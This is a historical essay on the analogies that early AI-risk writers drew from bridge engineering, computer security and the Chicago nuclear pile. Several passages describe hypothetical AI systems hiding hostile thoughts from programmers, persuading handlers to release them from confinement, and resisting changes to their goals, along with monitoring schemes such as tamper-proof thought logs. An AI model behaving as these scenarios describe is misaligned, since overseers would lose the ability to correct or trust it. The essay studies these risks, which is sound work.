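# Engineering-reliability and adversarial-security analogies in AI risk writing before 2014

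## Chance faults, intelligent attackers and the early writers on AI risk

Between 2000 and 2014, a few writers argued that artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm if it exceeded human ability in every area. No such system existed, so they had no failures to point to and explained the danger largely by comparison with older fields. They drew some comparisons from reliability engineering, which keeps bridges, reactors and spacecraft working despite wear, heavy use and human error, and others from computer security, where engineers expect deliberate attacks.

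A reliability analogy compares AI with a system that must withstand chance faults, heavy loads and its designers' mistakes, while a security analogy compares it with one that must withstand an intelligent opponent looking for flaws.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Security engineers had already distinguished chance faults from intelligent attackers. The best-known statement of the distinction is Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), which concerns cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of encrypted messages that computers use to establish whom they are dealing with. The paper showed that well-known protocols contained errors that went unnoticed for years, even though a typical protocol has only two to five messages and a program of that size ought to be easy to get right. Anderson and Needham attributed this to an opponent who can alter messages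 at will. A network controlled by an enemy gives wrong answers, chosen to mislead, at the worst possible moment. They called writing programs for such a network "programming Satan's computer", in contrast to the more common task of programming Murphy's computer, named after the saying that whatever can go wrong will.

One of their cases concerns a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to keep working overnight, while its mainframes were busy with other jobs. The machines could not consult the bank's records then, so the bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, and the machine checked the typed PIN against it. The encryption did not link the PIN to the account number on the same strip. Without breaking the encryption, a thief with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's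 money. Random damage would hardly ever have revealed the flaw, because a scratch makes the strip unreadable and almost never changes the account number to another customer's.

Another case was Needham's own. In 1978 he and Michael Schroeder had published a protocol in which two parties, by convention Alice and Bob, prove their identities by exchanging secret random numbers, each encrypted so that only the intended recipient can read it. Suppose that Alice opens a session with a dishonest third party, Charlie:

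1. Charlie decrypts Alice's number, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it to him under Alice's name.
2. Bob replies with Alice's number and one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them.
3. Charlie cannot read the reply, so he passes it on to Alice, who takes it for his.
4. Alice decrypts it and returns Bob's number to Charlie as proof of who she is.
5. Charlie forwards that number to Bob, who now believes that he is talking to Alice.

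Anderson and Needham compared this to a trick for beating a grandmaster at postal chess, in which a player takes on two grandmasters at once, as white against one and black against the other, and relays their moves between them. The fix was simply to put the parties' names in the messages, but nobody noticed for seventeen years that the protocol needed it.

Both cases depend on an exact account of what the opponent can do. In the protocols that Anderson and Needham went on to study, Charlie owns the network and can change any message on it, but he cannot read an encrypted message without the key, and everyone can trust a server called Sam. Such an account is called a threat model, and it describes what could make a system fail and what abilities and aims it would have. Satellite television companies had already faced attackers with this kind of power. When a customer stopped paying, the broadcaster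 sent a signal that told the decoder to disable the card, and pirates replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked the signal. Anderson and Needham drew a general rule from their cases, the Explicitness Principle, which requires designers to state their starting assumptions and goals openly.

The phrase about Satan's computer caught on. Schneier used it in his May 2001 foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* to distinguish three levels of difficulty. In ordinary programming, the programmer keeps working on the problem until the computer does what it should. A reliable program must also cope with random errors and mistakes, which is much harder, though engineers had by then built many critical systems to withstand Murphy's law. A secure program must work even when a malicious adversary repeatedly tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time, which Schneier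 called "another matter entirely".

Anderson and Needham had distinguished less sharply between chance faults and intelligent attackers. They reported surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which most real security failures came from people exploiting plain blunders in design and management. One electricity company sold its customers prepayment tokens and protected the value encoded in them, but left the tariff code unprotected. This led to tokens priced at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost for ever. A careless designer and a determined cheat both contributed to that failure. Anderson and Needham also hoped that practice with Satan's computer would help people program Murphy's, especially where a system has to tolerate faults.

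### The Singularity Institute and its vocabulary

On 15 June 2001, a month after the date on Schneier's foreword, the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a nearly book-length plan for making advanced AI safe. In 2000 he had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013 because Singularity University had bought its annual conference and the two names were easy to confuse (MIRI 2013). According to MIRI's own history, the Institute's original goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Over the three years after its founding, Yudkowsky came to think that giving such a machine human values would be a separate problem, and the Institute turned most of its research to that. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the Institute then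 spent several years mainly explaining the problem to other people, and made technical research its main work only in 2013. This may partly explain why its early writing relies so much on comparisons.

Three terms from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) recur in nearly everything that followed. Yudkowsky used one of them, "Friendly AI", for an AI that benefits humans and does not harm them once it can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. This must remain true at every later stage of the AI's growth, so a safeguard that works only while the AI is slow-witted or misinformed does not count. The term describes outward behaviour and does not specify a mechanism. Yudkowsky did not mean that programmers should copy the human instinct for friendship.

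A seed AI is an AI built to understand and improve its own design, and to use each improvement in making the next. The nearest thing to a precedent was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that consisted mostly of rules of thumb, some of which rewrote others. Yudkowsky considered it, in a sense, the first attempt at a seed AI, though it had no general intelligence.

A hard takeoff is an AI's rise from modest ability to superintelligence within hours or weeks. Yudkowsky planned for one partly out of caution, but he also thought it the most likely outcome. Others disagreed, including the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that one project could get so far ahead of the rest of the world and later debated the question with Yudkowsky at length.

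*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, records that Yudkowsky has since called most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. That includes the whole 2001 plan, though its vocabulary remained in use.

### Philosophers, cryptographers and critics

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, defined a superintelligence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and he cited Yudkowsky's plan on the importance of a friendly top goal. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave the subject an academic home. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected the arguments of the period, and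 Burden treats it as the end of an era.

Several of the others had first-hand experience of computer security. Wei Dai, a programmer who posted to the Cypherpunks mailing list in the mid-1990s, wrote Crypto++, a widely used encryption library. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), he recalled that he began it shortly after reading Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, because he wanted to strengthen the world's defences against anything like the hostile superhuman entity in the story. Nick Szabo had studied computer science at the same university as Dai and had arrived at similar ideas about digital money. By 2012 the two disagreed about AI. Szabo held that the only useful questions about it came from computer security, while Dai had stopped believing that security work was the best way to a good outcome. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of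 Louisville who had worked on biometric identification, wrote about ways of confining a dangerous AI.

Luke Muehlhauser joined the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) as a research fellow in September 2011 and soon became its executive director, serving until 2015. He wanted AI risk researchers to adopt the "security mindset", Bruce Schneier's name for the habit of asking how a system can be made to fail. MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* lists it among the traits the Institute looked for when hiring.

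Some of the critics were insiders. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was then chief technology officer of Webmind, wrote the first endorsement printed at the front of Yudkowsky's plan, and the Institute later paid for some of his research. In 2010 he publicly rejected the Institute's central fear. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published his own proposals for safe AI in 2001 and 2004. When he saw a draft of a later paper by Yudkowsky, he wrote in reply that one of its analogies, a story about a failed image classifier, did not apply in general to machines that learn from reward.

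In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He judged the Institute's claims for the importance of its work to be wrong and badly argued, and thought the work might increase the danger. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, commented that the complaints were in general either correct or not yet answered by the Institute in clear argumentative writing, and Karnofsky printed this comment at the top of the post. In a later essay published by Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky gave up his assumption that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned.

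### Four causes of failure

The early writers on AI risk could mean several different things by "unsafe AI." Their scenarios contain four causes of failure: chance or overload, a misunderstanding by the designers, a process too fast for its operators to keep up with, and a deliberate search for flaws. Yudkowsky touched on all four in 2001, in two tables of assumptions that he thought a careful designer should make.

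Faults can come from chance or overload, as when a part breaks, a stray particle of radiation flips a memory cell from 0 to 1, or a load is heavier than anyone planned for. Nobody intends these faults, and nothing steers them towards the weakest point. Yudkowsky told designers to assume error-prone hardware and buggy software, and he wanted Friendliness to survive both.

If designers misunderstand their task, they can build the wrong machine even though every part works as designed. Yudkowsky's list covers this case with the assumption that the programmers make fundamental philosophical errors. Bostrom imagined a well-meaning team that makes a mistake in designing the goal system and so produces a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

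By definition, an AI in a hard takeoff would change faster than its operators could notice and respond. Yudkowsky therefore advised designers not to count on human input while the AI is changing itself, or on anyone being able to shut down the first version.

A deliberate search for flaws requires a searcher that tries one approach after another until one gets past the safeguards. Charlie is such a searcher, and in the case of AI the searcher could be a human criminal or the AI itself. The closest entry in Yudkowsky's tables is an AI whose thinking the programmers cannot read, and which would probably succeed in hiding hostile thoughts if it tried. Bostrom supposed that even a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer, with only a text interface, might persuade its handlers to release it.

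Bostrom's story of the paperclip maker involves both a design error and a capable adversary. The error comes first. If the machine's rise takes days, nobody has time to correct the error, and from then on the machine resists as strongly as it can any attempt to change its goal. Writers will look for help from either people who check specifications or people who know how to hold off a capable enemy, depending on whether they focus on the initial error or the later resistance.

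### What an analogy brings with it

Comparing AI with an older field therefore implies a threat model and a remedy. A comparison with a bridge suggests that the danger is load and the remedy is extra strength. A comparison with a cipher suggests that the danger is an attacker and that skilled people should try to break the design before anyone relies on it. A writer can use either analogy without stating its threat model or remedy, whereas under the Explicitness Principle, protocol designers must not leave such assumptions unstated.

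*What is Friendly AI?* (May 2001), a short introduction to the Singularity Institute's theory, compares the neglect of safety features in early AI projects with the Y2K bug, the fault in older software that stored years as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. Storing four digits is trivial for a programmer who thinks of it in advance but very expensive to arrange afterwards. The threat in this comparison is an oversight rather than an attacker. The oversight becomes harder to correct as more work is built on it, so the remedy is to include the right features early. The comparison also assumes that the programmer can know beforehand what the right feature is, as anybody could have known that years have four digits.

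*What is Friendly AI?* also warns against reasoning about AIs by analogy with people. Someone who pictures an AI as a resentful servant expects rebellion and adds restraints to prevent it. If resentment is a product of human evolution and will not appear in a machine unless a programmer puts it there, those restraints are unnecessary and guard against the wrong malfunction.

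## Bridges and safety margins as a model for AI design

Bridges are the simplest of the reliability analogies, and Yudkowsky used them twice. In his 2001 plan, he used a toll bridge to show how a designer should choose assumptions. In a book chapter he drafted in 2006, he used a bridge for 30-ton vehicles to show how engineers can be sure of anything about a complicated structure.

### The toll bridge

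In Yudkowsky's example, a company is planning a toll bridge without knowing how many people will use it. The planner who forecasts revenue cautiously assumes half the expected number of drivers. The engineer cautiously assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Both estimates are conservative, but they differ because low traffic would ruin the company and heavy traffic would break the bridge.

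In engineering, a conservative assumption makes the design task harder, so a design that meets it is safer. Yudkowsky thought that futurists used the word as planners do, for modest predictions. A cautious forecaster supposes that an AI will need nearly human intelligence before it can start to improve itself, will then take months or years to surpass people, and will have to cooperate with them to get by in the world economy. A design that relies on these predictions fails if they are false. Yudkowsky's designer instead assumes that a system without general intelligence can start to improve itself, that a hard takeoff follows, and that the AI has its own nanotechnology and does not need to bargain with anyone. The designer also assumes that the AI must be right the first time.

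Yudkowsky supported this choice with another bridge analogy. A minivan can cross a bridge built for tanks, but a tank cannot safely cross one built for minivans. Similarly, an AI that stays Friendly when it has powerful nanotechnology would probably stay Friendly when running a city's traffic system, but good behaviour in traffic control is little evidence that an AI would stay Friendly with nanotechnology.

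The stakes also differ, since a traffic controller is responsible for the lives of a few million people and the more powerful AI could affect billions. On simple arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the more powerful AI deserves as much weight as a certainty of the traffic controller. Yudkowsky did not treat this arithmetic as a strict rule, but he concluded from it that designers should consider stakes as well as probability when choosing which scenarios to prepare for.

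Bridge designers give more weight to probability than Yudkowsky did. For *A Computer Science Perspective of Bridge Design* (1986), Spector and Gifford interviewed Gerard Fox, who had designed bridges for 38 years. Fox explained that designers check a bridge against selected combinations of loads. They do not combine traffic with a full hurricane, because nobody drives across in one. They may use a very low safety factor for major earthquakes, which are rare, and a high one for ordinary traffic. This is reasonable when the worst outcome is the loss of one bridge. Yudkowsky's rule is stricter than normal engineering practice, and its justification is his claim that a failure could deprive humanity of its future.

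He also saw that a designer can make assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. For example, he was not sure that any amount of programming or training could give the first self-improving system values that would last until it surpassed human intelligence, if that system started out stupid enough.

### Oversolving the problem

Yudkowsky wanted overdesign where extra strength was easy to add. He expected the first AI to run on fairly conventional multiprocessor computers, but thought it fair to require a method that would also work on irregular arrays of reprogrammable chips prone to radiation errors. He wanted Friendliness to survive flipped bits, changes that had reached only part of the system, and any number of programming errors.

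Yudkowsky worried less about radiation flipping a bit than about a seed AI repeatedly rebuilding its own mind, which is a far greater disturbance. He reasoned that a design too delicate to survive a flipped bit was probably too delicate to survive the rebuilding. He did not expect this tolerance to take very much work, since a self-modifying AI could write the necessary code, although this might be difficult for an AI below human level.

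He wrote that the designers should aim to "oversolve" the problem, so that they could look back and see that they had won easily, with plenty of safety margin (the amount by which a design exceeds the load it is expected to bear). He added that only in Hollywood does the hero disarm the bomb with three seconds left on the timer. In his view, the future always holds one more surprise than the planners foresaw, so a plan that only just covers the foreseen problems will probably fail.

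The best argument for safety margins is that they protect against several problems without the engineer having to know which will occur. Doubling a girder's strength gives some protection against a heavier truck, a poor batch of steel and an arithmetic mistake.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to the programmers, who he thought were nearly certain to make errors. He distinguished the content of an AI's values from the architecture with which it learns and corrects them. Any particular mistake in the content was still unacceptable, but designers could assume they would make some and build an architecture that could repair them. The more errors the architecture can repair, the less its safety depends on assuming that the programmers are competent.

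### The 30-ton bridge

The other bridge example appears in Yudkowsky (2006), the draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in the Oxford University Press collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The example addresses the obvious difficulty that people seem unable to promise an intelligent machine will be safe if they cannot predict what it will do.

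Yudkowsky granted that such prediction is impossible in general, citing a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of a program's input-output behavior. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

Multiplication is a simple example. Suppose that somebody owned a checker that could examine any program and report correctly whether it multiplies two numbers. The owner could then find out whether any other program, P, ever finishes:

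1. Write a new program that accepts two numbers, runs P, and multiplies the numbers only after P has finished.
2. If P finishes, the new program multiplies. If P runs for ever, the new program never gives an answer.
3. Give the new program to the checker, whose verdict reveals whether P finishes.

Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle this question for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

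Engineers nevertheless build chips that multiply reliably, because they deliberately use designs that they understand. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for determining what any given program does, but engineers can still establish what one carefully chosen program does. Similarly, civil engineers cannot say whether an arbitrary structure would support a 30-ton vehicle, but they only need to design one bridge that they know will.

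Yudkowsky wrote that bridge engineers have two tools, the choice of initial conditions and the safety margin. They can choose a structure that their theory can analyze. The margin then lets them claim only that the bridge will support at least 30 tons, without calculating the exact weight at which it would fail. He added that rigorously proving this vaguer claim may take much of the same theory as the exact calculation, so a safety margin does not replace understanding.

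For Yudkowsky, the corresponding task in AI is to choose one particular powerful optimizer that researchers have sound reasons to say will have good effects. An optimizer is a process that searches among options for those scoring highest on some measure. Researchers do not have to predict how an arbitrary design would behave, and Yudkowsky warned against predicting what "AIs" in general will do.

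Later writers have made the logical part of this argument more formal. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, used Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide, for every AI, whether its outputs always meet a given standard. They also showed that designers can build infinitely many systems with proven good behaviour if they start from components that have such a proof and combine them only by operations that preserve it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argued against hoping for a general solution, but accepted that undecidability results describe the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

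In the simplest design that Melo and colleagues described, a "judge" program inspects each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless substitute, but they wrote that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge. Bridge designers hardly have this problem, because everyone can recognise a collapse. A system can also fail even when each of its parts is sound. For example, a language model that always stops can become an agent that never does if a programmer puts it in a loop. Fox made a similar point about bridges, telling Spector and Gifford that connecting the components was probably the most important part of the design because so much goes wrong there.

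### Engineers and alchemists

Yudkowsky contrasted the civil engineer with the alchemist. The alchemist expected a certain series of reagents to turn lead into gold, but could not say how much gold a given amount of lead would yield, or why the same series would not turn gold into lead. His reasons for wanting gold were clear, but they were not reasons to expect that the reagents would produce it.

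Yudkowsky saw the same wishful thinking in early AI researchers who believed that a layered neural network would be intelligent if they trained it by backpropagation, which adjusts the network's connections to reduce its errors. He feared that later researchers would be equally vague about friendliness and might accumulate algorithms that happened to work, much as natural selection accumulates chance mutations, until they had a powerful system they did not deeply understand. He thought that not knowing how to build a friendly AI was not deadly in itself, if researchers knew they were ignorant. The path to catastrophe he described begins when they mistakenly believe that their AI will be friendly.

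The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had already compared software engineers to alchemists in a 1988 talk, *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*. Testing can reveal bugs in a program but can never show that it has none, and he thought people who responded by refining their tests were like alchemists refining their purifications.

Yudkowsky's own example has held up only in part. Large language models are layered networks trained by backpropagation, so the method has achieved far more than a comparison with alchemy would suggest. But their makers still cannot rate them as an engineer rates a bridge. Großmann notes that verifying even simple properties of one common type of network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case as the networks grow.

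In both of Yudkowsky's bridge examples, the danger comes from heavy traffic and fallible builders, not from an enemy. The 2006 draft divides failed attempts at Friendly AI into technical failure, in which the system does not work as its builders think it does, and philosophical failure, in which they try to build the wrong thing and would help nobody even if they succeeded. Both are mistakes by the builders, and the remedy is to understand the design thoroughly and then make it stronger than the calculations require.

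### A load without a unit

Bridge designers can apply this remedy because they measure loads. Fox described an American national specification that sets the traffic a highway bridge must carry in terms of weight, number and frequency. A slide from a 2002 talk by the computer scientist David Patterson, *Learning from other fields*, gives the usual margin as three to six times the calculated load. By that rule, a bridge for 30-ton vehicles would hold 90 to 180 tons. The slide ends with the question of what the computer scientist's version of a safety margin is.

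Engineers can get a safety margin wrong even when loads can be measured in tons. The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907 because its designers had underestimated the structure's weight and did not understand how such large members could buckle. Fox judged their safety factor too small for the state of knowledge at the time. Designers need a larger margin when they know less, but the extent of their ignorance is the hardest thing for them to measure.

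Dijkstra doubted that the idea of safety margins carries over to software. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, he argued that most familiar devices behave continuously, so someone who tries a hammer on the smallest and largest nails can trust it with every size between. In a program, he argued, changing a single bit can have the most drastic consequences, and there is no meaningful scale on which small changes always have small effects.

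He returned to the point in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*, where he considered a store of n bits and treated flipping one bit as the smallest possible change. For example, 32 bits can represent every whole number from 0 to about 4.3 billion. Getting from the pattern for 0 to the pattern for the largest number takes at most 32 flips, so each flip must change the value by more than 134 million on average. This is true no matter which pattern represents which number, so some flips always have enormous effects.

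Engineers can still provide a margin against faults that they can count. If a computer stores three copies of each bit and uses the majority value, one flipped copy does no harm. This redundancy can protect against Yudkowsky's radiation errors, but not against his "any number of programming errors", because all three copies of a faulty program contain the same faults. Dijkstra's objection is therefore strongest against the analogy's most important use, protecting the system from its designers' mistakes.

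It is also unclear what the load on an AI would be. It might be the AI's power over the world, the size of the changes it makes to its own mind, or the number of mistakes its programmers have made. The comparison of minivans and tanks relies on a single scale of difficulty, since a bridge that holds tanks will almost certainly hold minivans. Yudkowsky's own account of mistakes does not fit such a scale. He expected blunders to become rarer as an AI became more intelligent, so a young AI might fail at tasks that a superintelligent one would perform safely.

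Yudkowsky's October 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* came closest to providing a unit. He proposed measuring an optimizer by how small a target it hits. His method was to rank all possible outcomes by the optimizer's preferences, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total number. If an optimizer reaches the best of about a million outcomes, random choice would do as well about one time in a million. This amounts to 20 bits, because 2^20 is about a million.

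Yudkowsky presented this as calculable, at least in theory. It corresponds to the weight of a truck crossing a bridge, but he gave no figure corresponding to the bridge's strength, such as the number of bits that a goal system could withstand before it stopped being Friendly. Without such a figure, a designer can keep adding safeguards and still not know whether the design can bear six times its load or less than its full load.

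### Refrigerators and layers of checks

The 2001 plan also overdesigns in a more practical way, by adding checks. The typical danger they guard against is what Yudkowsky called a non-malicious mistake, in which an AI has sound goals but fails to achieve them, like a person who puts on shoes before socks.

Suppose an AI is about to drop a refrigerator out of a third-storey window. To avoid hurting anyone, it has to know that heavy objects fall and that blunt impacts injure people, and it needs enough computing power to work out the consequences. It must also recognise that this action calls for more thought than opening a bottle of Coke. If it spends only a moment's computation on the decision, its benevolence will not protect anyone below.

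Yudkowsky proposed layered mistake detection. While the AI is inventing a plan, it makes only quick checks for local problems. Once the plan is complete, it checks whether the action could have large or irreversible consequences, which determines how far ahead it needs to look. It then checks whether those consequences are bad. The search that takes the most computation therefore runs once, on the finished plan, rather than on every alternative the AI considered. Yudkowsky regarded this as a stopgap until the AI had coherent general intelligence, because considering danger only after making a plan solves just part of the problem.

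He also noted that a harmful action might escape every check in the scheme if it consisted of many tiny ones, as when an AI damages its whole memory through a million small decisions. He thought any AI capable of harming a human would have overcome this weakness, but that was not the conservative assumption, so he suggested further precautions. An AI that still had the weakness could look far ahead before every action, however trivial, and act on the world only one step at a time.

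Yudkowsky argued that such precautions should work because less serious mistakes would show up before more serious ones. Observers should see about a hundred innocent mistakes before one that affects Friendliness, and several dozen unrecoverable crashes before a catastrophic failure (one that makes the AI stop wanting to be Friendly). They should also see several dozen obvious catastrophic failures before one that goes unnoticed. If they have never seen an innocent mistake cause a catastrophic failure, they can therefore be fairly confident that it has never happened.

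Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to breeding AIs by artificial evolution, a method he considered unsafe. He proposed a safety margin in which the AI in charge would screen every mutation twice. The first screening would use a tenth of the available computing power and be good enough to catch every suspected failure by itself, and the second would use all of it. If a harmful mutation ever got past the first screening, the project should abandon the whole procedure, even if the second caught it. He expected a thousand such warnings before a harmful mutation got past both.

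This tenfold reserve is the plan's closest equivalent to the strength of a girder, but it is a reserve of checking power. The forecast of a thousand warnings depends on Yudkowsky's assumption that most harmful mutations would be easy to spot and that well-hidden ones would be rare, as one might expect of accidents. The forecast would fail if something were producing mutations that were good at passing the screenings.

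### The flight recorder

Yudkowsky recognized that an AI might become clever enough to hide faults from its programmers before it was clever enough to find them in its own code. In his "Nightmare Scenario", a young AI at this stage makes an innocent error that wrecks its goal system, and the programmers miss it.

One of his precautions was a flight recorder. If the hardware is completely deterministic and the recorder logs every input with its exact timing, engineers can reconstruct any past state of the AI and confirm that nothing unrecorded, such as a bit flipped by radiation, ever affected it.

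Yudkowsky considered another use of the recorder more important. An AI that turned against its programmers would at some moment form the intention to hide its thoughts. With a recorder, people could search for that moment as long as they liked, using better tools each year, instead of having to notice the intention before the AI concealed it. The AI would therefore have to hide its intention from future tools as well as current ones. For the same reason, the log had to be impossible to alter, and programmers had to develop the tools for reading it without help from the AI.

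A full verification would take as much computing power as the AI had used since its creation, and Yudkowsky did not expect the Singularity Institute to be able to afford a recorder at the start. A cooperative AI could instead help build a cheaper subsystem that wrote readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to a tamper-proof log. This would work only if the intention to hide something appeared in the summaries before the AI could act on it.

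Unlike an aircraft's flight recorder, Yudkowsky's version for AI has to allow for the possibility that the system it monitors conceals its faults. He thought the recorder would do far more to relieve anxiety than to reduce risk, and that it was necessary only for people who regarded the AI as an adversary, an attitude he rejected.

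## Reactors, spacecraft and getting it right the first time

Yudkowsky's 2006 draft also compares AI with the first nuclear reactor, where a tiny difference in conditions separates a reaction that dies out from one that keeps growing. The danger in this comparison is that a system crosses a threshold and then changes faster than its operators can respond. An overloaded bridge can also collapse suddenly, but its owners usually have years to inspect it, restrict traffic and replace weak parts. A second argument, often made alongside the reactor comparison, is that a failure after the threshold is crossed could never be repaired, so the builders must "get it right the first time".

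### The squash court in Chicago

Yudkowsky (2006) told the reactor story to people who thought AI could not improve suddenly because AI research had always been slow. He called it a loosely analogous historical surprise and took it mainly from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team was stacking layers of graphite and uranium into a structure they called a pile.

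When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another is called k. If k is below 1, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between layers 56 and 57. A crew finished layer 57 on the night of 1 December 1942. They left cadmium-covered rods inside the pile to absorb neutrons and keep k below 1.

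The next day Fermi had all the rods but one withdrawn and the last one pulled out in stages. After each stage the counters clicked faster and then levelled off, as he had predicted. Before lunch an automatic rod crashed into the pile and stopped the experiment. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, somebody had set it too low during a safety check. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the last rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the trace on the recorder would climb without levelling off.

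Yudkowsky drew two morals from the pile. The first was that people should not confuse the speed of AI research with the speed of an AI. Physicists took years to build the pile, but once it existed, events inside it happened on the timescale of nuclear interactions. The second was that a self-improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average is hugely different from one that triggers 1.0006. Steady effort can therefore produce an abrupt change when it crosses that threshold, as it did when the physicists slowly added material to the pile.

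AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that Yudkowsky's analogy is about how a single pile went from almost inert to extremely reactive, not about how much more powerful atomic bombs were than earlier explosives.

### The arithmetic of 1.0006

The United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* gives 1.0006 as the value of k for the Chicago pile with every absorber removed. A k this close to 1 barely changes the number of neutrons over a single generation. A population of 10,000 becomes 10,006 at k = 1.0006 and 9,994 at k = 0.9994.

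After n generations, the number of neutrons is the starting number multiplied by k to the power n. It doubles when n = ln 2 / ln k, which is about 1,156 generations for k = 1.0006. At k = 0.9994 it halves in almost exactly the same number of generations. After ten such periods, the original 10,000 neutrons become about 10 million at k = 1.0006 and about 10 at k = 0.9994.

The same formula explains why the trace kept levelling off. Below the threshold, one neutron leads to 1 + k + k² + ... neutrons in all, counting itself, which sum to 1 / (1 − k). This is 100 at k = 0.99, 1,000 at k = 0.999 and about 1,667 at k = 0.9994. At k = 1 the sum has no limit. Stray neutrons constantly start new chains in a pile, so while k was below 1, the count rose to a higher level and stayed there each time Fermi pulled the rod out a little.

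An observer who knew only the levels would have seen the pile respond more strongly to each adjustment but always settle down. This part of the analogy serves Yudkowsky's purpose best, because a long record of AI systems whose improvements died away would not show that the next, slightly better system's improvements would die away too.

### Why Fermi could stop the reaction

The arithmetic is in generations, but the danger depends on how long each one lasts. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that the radioactivity doubled every two minutes. Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes, or fourteen doublings, when the radioactivity had risen about 16,000-fold. At 1,156 generations per doubling, an average generation took about a tenth of a second.

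The chain reaction in the Chicago pile grows very slowly for a nuclear process. In *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, Baker, Bistline and colleagues (1945) explained that fission produces prompt neutrons, which emerge almost instantly, and delayed neutrons, which emerge on the order of seconds later. Only about 0.65% of the neutrons are delayed, but the reactor can be controlled only because of them. In the Chicago pile, every 10,000 neutrons are followed by 10,006, of which about 65 are delayed. The other 9,941 are too few to replace the previous generation, so the reaction can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive.

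The Smyth Report adds that the intensity took about four hours to double with a rod one centimetre beyond the critical position, and that any one of the cadmium strips could stop the reaction. On the first day the pile produced at most half a watt. Ten days later the team ran it at about 200 watts and went no higher because of the radiation in and around the building.

A reactor becomes far more dangerous at prompt criticality, when prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction. Fermi had gone only about a tenth of the way from k = 1 to that point. In early 1945 Baker and colleagues deliberately crossed it at Los Alamos by dropping a slug of uranium compound through a hole in a larger assembly. For about a hundredth of a second, as the slug passed through, the number of prompt neutrons grew by a factor of up to a trillion, which is forty doublings, or one every quarter of a millisecond on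 average. In one burst the material heated at about 2,000°C per second.

Yudkowsky's first moral fits the Los Alamos experiment much better than the Chicago one. His 2006 draft leaves out delayed neutrons, and the reaction he described grew on a human timescale. His retelling in the blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* mentions that some neutrons appear after a delay. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* emphasizes them much more, because Fermi's team knew about both prompt and delayed neutrons beforehand and chose their stopping point accordingly.

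They also measured how close the pile was to the threshold. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the growing pile, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. They then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's activity. This number falls to zero as k approaches 1, so they could predict the critical layer by plotting it against the number of layers and extending the line. The pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required, because the earlier experiments had led them to underestimate k. A team that relied on those estimates instead of measuring would have kept stacking and passed the threshold without expecting to.

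### Slow steps in self-improvement

AI development may have slow steps that act like delayed neutrons in a reactor. Some improvements might have to wait for a long experiment, a delivery of chips or a person's decision. If the improvements that didn't have to wait each triggered, on average, fewer than one further improvement, the process could grow only as fast as the slow steps allowed, and people would have time to stop it.

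Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. The equivalent of prompt criticality would be the point in that range where the automated steps could sustain growth without the human ones. A project could therefore improve itself at a manageable rate for years, then speed up greatly after automating one more step.

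The protection is also less secure than in a reactor. The proportion of delayed neutrons is a physical property of the fuel, which the Chicago team could not have lowered by working harder, whereas AI developers can remove slow steps and have good reason to, because waiting is expensive. Yudkowsky had already refused to rely on such delays in 2001, when he told designers to prepare for a hard takeoff.

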